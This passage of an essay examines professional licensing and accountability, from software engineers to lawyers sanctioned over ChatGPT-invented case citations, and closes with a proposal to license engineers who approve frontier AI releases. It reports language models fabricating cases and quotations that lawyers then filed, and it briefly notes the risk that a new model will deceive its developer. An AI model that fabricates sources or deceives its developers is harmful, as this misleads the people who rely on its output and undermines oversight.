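Supporters of licensing answered that many software failures came from ignoring simple, well-known design principles, which some programmers had never heard of. A medical licence spares patients from having to check whether a doctor went to medical school, even though it does not show that the doctor is the best in town. Supporters also wanted laws requiring a licensed engineer to take charge of critical software projects. By 2002 Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialised in software, though few had trained in computer science.

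The ACM argued strongly against the licence on offer but less strongly against licensing in general, since a legislature could have written a different examination or narrowed the industrial exemption. The lack of an agreed body of knowledge was a more serious problem, because an examiner cannot fail candidates for not knowing what experts still dispute.

After four years of licensing in Texas, two sceptical professors reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had had "practically no effect", good or bad, and that no student had asked them about it. A national examination followed in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, according to the examiners' council, NCEES, which dropped it after April 2019. IEEE-USA InSight blamed the failure on the general engineering examination, which candidates had to pass first and which many good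 software engineers had not studied for.

The low numbers show that few people wanted a licence they did not need. They are not evidence of whether a compulsory licence would have made software safer, because no state imposed one on the companies that write most software.

### Mata v. Avianca

Lawyers are a better test of personal duty. They all need a licence, a named lawyer signs each court filing, and judges can punish a lawyer who files something false. Since 2023, many lawyers have used language models, which sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist.

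Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. When Avianca argued that he had sued too late, his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find cases that supported Mata. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. According to *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), LoDuca checked the filing's style but did not read any of the decisions it cited.

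Avianca's lawyers reported two weeks later that they could not find seven of the cases. The judge, Kevin Castel, could not find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed extracts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT. One was from a decision called "Varghese", in which the injured passenger's name and the facts of the claim changed partway through. Schwartz had looked for the full decision and not found it, but did not believe ChatGPT could have made it up.

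Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" over what they file. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. He penalized them partly for lying. LoDuca had falsely claimed to be on holiday when he asked for more time, and neither lawyer had admitted the problem when Avianca raised it.

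LoDuca's signature was supposed to be a safeguard, but he treated it as a formality, much as BAE Systems treated the Nimrod's safety case. The legal system still found the mistake, because the opposing side had a reason to check every citation and the judge had the power to demand an explanation, two checks that few other users of language models face.

### Opinion 512 and Ayinde

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) explained in Formal Opinion 512 how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect their clients' secrets and check its output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. Law firm managers must set clear policies on the use of generative AI. The opinion is only advice, because state authorities license and discipline lawyers.

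The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the result. It dropped the proposal after critics pointed out that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents. A certificate might have reminded some lawyers to check, but LoDuca had signed his document under penalty of perjury without reading the cases.

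England's High Court dealt with two cases together in June 2025. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim. In the other case, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court decided against contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, and referred the lawyers to their regulators. According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), the court also said that heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure their colleagues understand their duties, and that courts will ask in future cases whether they did.

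A policy alone may not be enough. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees. When someone pointed out that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

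### Have sanctions reduced fake citations?

The French researcher Damien Charlotin began collecting court decisions about AI-invented material in April 2025. He had found 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The decisions come from dozens of countries, but mostly from the United States, where court records are easier to search.

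Lawyers were involved in a minority of the American cases. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 entries involving a lawyer and 885 involving people who represented themselves. The lawyers' entries rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025. There were 361 in 2026 by 12 October, or about 38 a month, compared with 17 a month in 2025. These increases came after *Mata* had made headlines around the world.

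In February 2026 the appeals court that had dropped its certification rule fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was "getting worse—not better". ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports larger penalties in March: $109,700 in penalties and costs against one lawyer in Oregon and a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court.

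The worldwide count then seemed to fall. Robert gives Charlotin's figures as 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools rather than the larger penalties.

Part of the fall may not be real, because Charlotin often finds decisions months after courts issue them. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they count cases by decision date, the other 944 cases date from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so he must have added about 230 older cases since then, a third of the earlier total. If late additions raised the third quarter's figure by 23% and left the first quarter's unchanged, there would be no fall between them.

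Even a complete count would need careful interpretation. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

Recorded cases = N × h × d

Here N is the number of filings that people write with AI, h is the share that still contain invented material when they reach the court, and d is the chance that a court notices that material and writes about it. Suppose people submit a million of these filings in a quarter, 1% contain invented material, and courts write about 4% of those. The database would gain 400 cases. If N doubled and h halved, it would still gain 400, even though each filing would be half as likely to contain invented material.

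The count can also fall without any improvement. If d dropped from 4% to 3% because the mistakes became harder to spot, the 400 cases would become 300. Elrod observes that AI tools now often attach false quotations to real cases, which a reader can catch only by opening the decision. But detection could also have improved, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and have software to help. The true number of bad filings would then have fallen faster than the count.

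Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help separate the effect of professional discipline from that of better models. Both groups have better models and can be fined, but only lawyers can lose a licence. If cases involving lawyers fell faster, discipline would be a more likely explanation, though lawyers may also buy better tools.

A court could measure h directly by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a similar check of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, and estimates that papers from 2025 alone contained at least 146,932 invented references. Reviewers and editors had caught only a fraction of them. Scientists also put their names on their work, but they do not need a licence to publish and rarely lose anything over a bad reference.

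Charlotin doesn't think there are very many cases, "all things considered", and he is right compared with the millions of documents that courts receive each year. But each case counts equally in the database, whether it involves one wrong citation by a first-time litigant or a far more dangerous mistake. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer because ChatGPT had invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

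### What a careless lawyer can lose

The usual fine alone is too small to make checking worthwhile. If checking 20 citations takes 100 minutes, it costs $500 at $300 an hour. If skipping the check carries a 5% risk of getting caught and a $3,000 penalty, the expected cost is only $150. The $3,000 figure is the median among the 158 entries for American lawyers in which Vaquill found a penalty or an award of costs, though most entries had neither.

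Checking makes financial sense when a lawyer's livelihood is at risk. If getting caught costs $50,000 in lost clients and months without work, the same 5% risk has an expected cost of $2,500, five times the cost of checking. Courts and regulators sometimes impose such penalties. Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day in 2023, with 90 days to serve, after he blamed an intern for ChatGPT's mistakes. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries. Several courts wrote that they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the mistake promptly, which gives lawyers a reason to report errors, as immunity does for pilots.

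### The people who build the models

People who build language models face no similar threat. Codes of ethics cover them in theory. In 1999 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society adopted a code for software engineers, under which engineers should approve software only if they have good grounds to believe it is safe. The ACM can expel members who break its rules, but nobody needs to be a member to work at an AI company. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 168 students and professional developers ethical dilemmas and asked some of them to consider the ACM's general code. This group's answers did not measurably differ from the others'.

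The law has started to protect employees who report dangers from AI. California's SB 53 covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at frontier developers. Their employers may not punish them for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The employees must have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

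These protections don't cover an engineer who works on something other than safety, or who goes to the press. SB 53 also lets employees report a danger without requiring them to, whereas a licensed engineer must refuse to seal an unsafe bridge. Employees may have strong financial reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company.

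On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. So the concern went well beyond a few dissidents. But signing a letter is much easier than refusing to work on a particular model, and the companies could continue their work while the government considered its answer.

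Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

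Robinson's criticism deserves weight because his job gave him a close view of the evidence behind OpenAI's claims. Still, outsiders can't check a claim as vague as "broken", and employees who resign and speak publicly about safety are usually the dissatisfied ones. An independent investigator could settle some of the disagreement by finding out how often safety staff objected to a release and what happened next.

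A resignation can draw public attention, as these did, but it doesn't stop the work. The developer can appoint someone else the next day to write its next safety report, and it has lost an internal critic. If the law required a licensed person to approve each release, the developer would have to find a replacement willing to risk their licence.

### Should AI engineers need a licence?

BCS, the British professional body for computing, recommended in 2023 that people in high-stakes computing jobs, particularly in AI, should have to register and meet independent standards of competence and ethics. Most of the ACM's objections to licensing software engineers also apply to this proposal, some more strongly. An examination that changes every three years would be badly out of date in a field where new models appear every few months. Nearly all of these people work for companies, so a licence with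 the usual industrial exemption would not cover them.

Lawmakers could avoid licensing thousands of people by following the practice for buildings, where only the person who approves the design needs a licence. An AI company would have to name one or more licensed engineers to approve each major release. These engineers would have access to all the test results and a duty to refuse approval if the evidence was inadequate.

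The meaning of such a signature is unclear. A bridge engineer can calculate the load a beam will carry, but nobody can reliably calculate whether a new model will deceive its developer. The engineer could honestly certify more modest claims, such as that the company had completed its planned tests, that it had answered every objection from safety employees, and that the released model was the one tested. Such a certificate would have been useful at OpenAI, where staff let testing continue after a warning in June 2026.

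Only a few companies train frontier models, so an engineer who refuses to sign may find it harder to get another job in the field than a bridge engineer, who has hundreds of possible employers. The company might also use the signatory as a scapegoat, like the nurse blamed for missing a chatbot's mistake. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of scapegoating by also punishing the company when its managers withheld evidence or pressed the engineer to sign.

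### Duties on users and the maker's incentives

In all the court cases above, the tool's user paid, not its maker. Suppose a flaw in a legal research tool costs lawyers, clients and courts $50 million a year, and the maker could fix it for $5 million. The repair would bring a net gain of $45 million. But a maker that bears none of the loss will pay for the repair only if it expects at least $5 million in extra sales or avoided cancellations.

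Lawyers have licences to protect, which gives them good reason to pay more for a tool that invents less and so pass some of the pressure on to its maker. Charlotin thinks models have improved, which suggests that makers do respond to some incentive. But customers need to know which tools are worse, and 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers do not identify the tool. Specialist products are not necessarily safe either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or false answers at rates between 17% and 33% in legal research systems that look up real documents before answering.

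The duty is best placed on whoever can catch the mistake most easily. A lawyer can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, so it makes sense to hold the lawyer responsible for citing one that doesn't. If a supplier's latest update doubled the rate of false quotations, no lawyer could find that out, but the supplier could detect it with regression tests. A court or regulator could require the supplier to publish the results.
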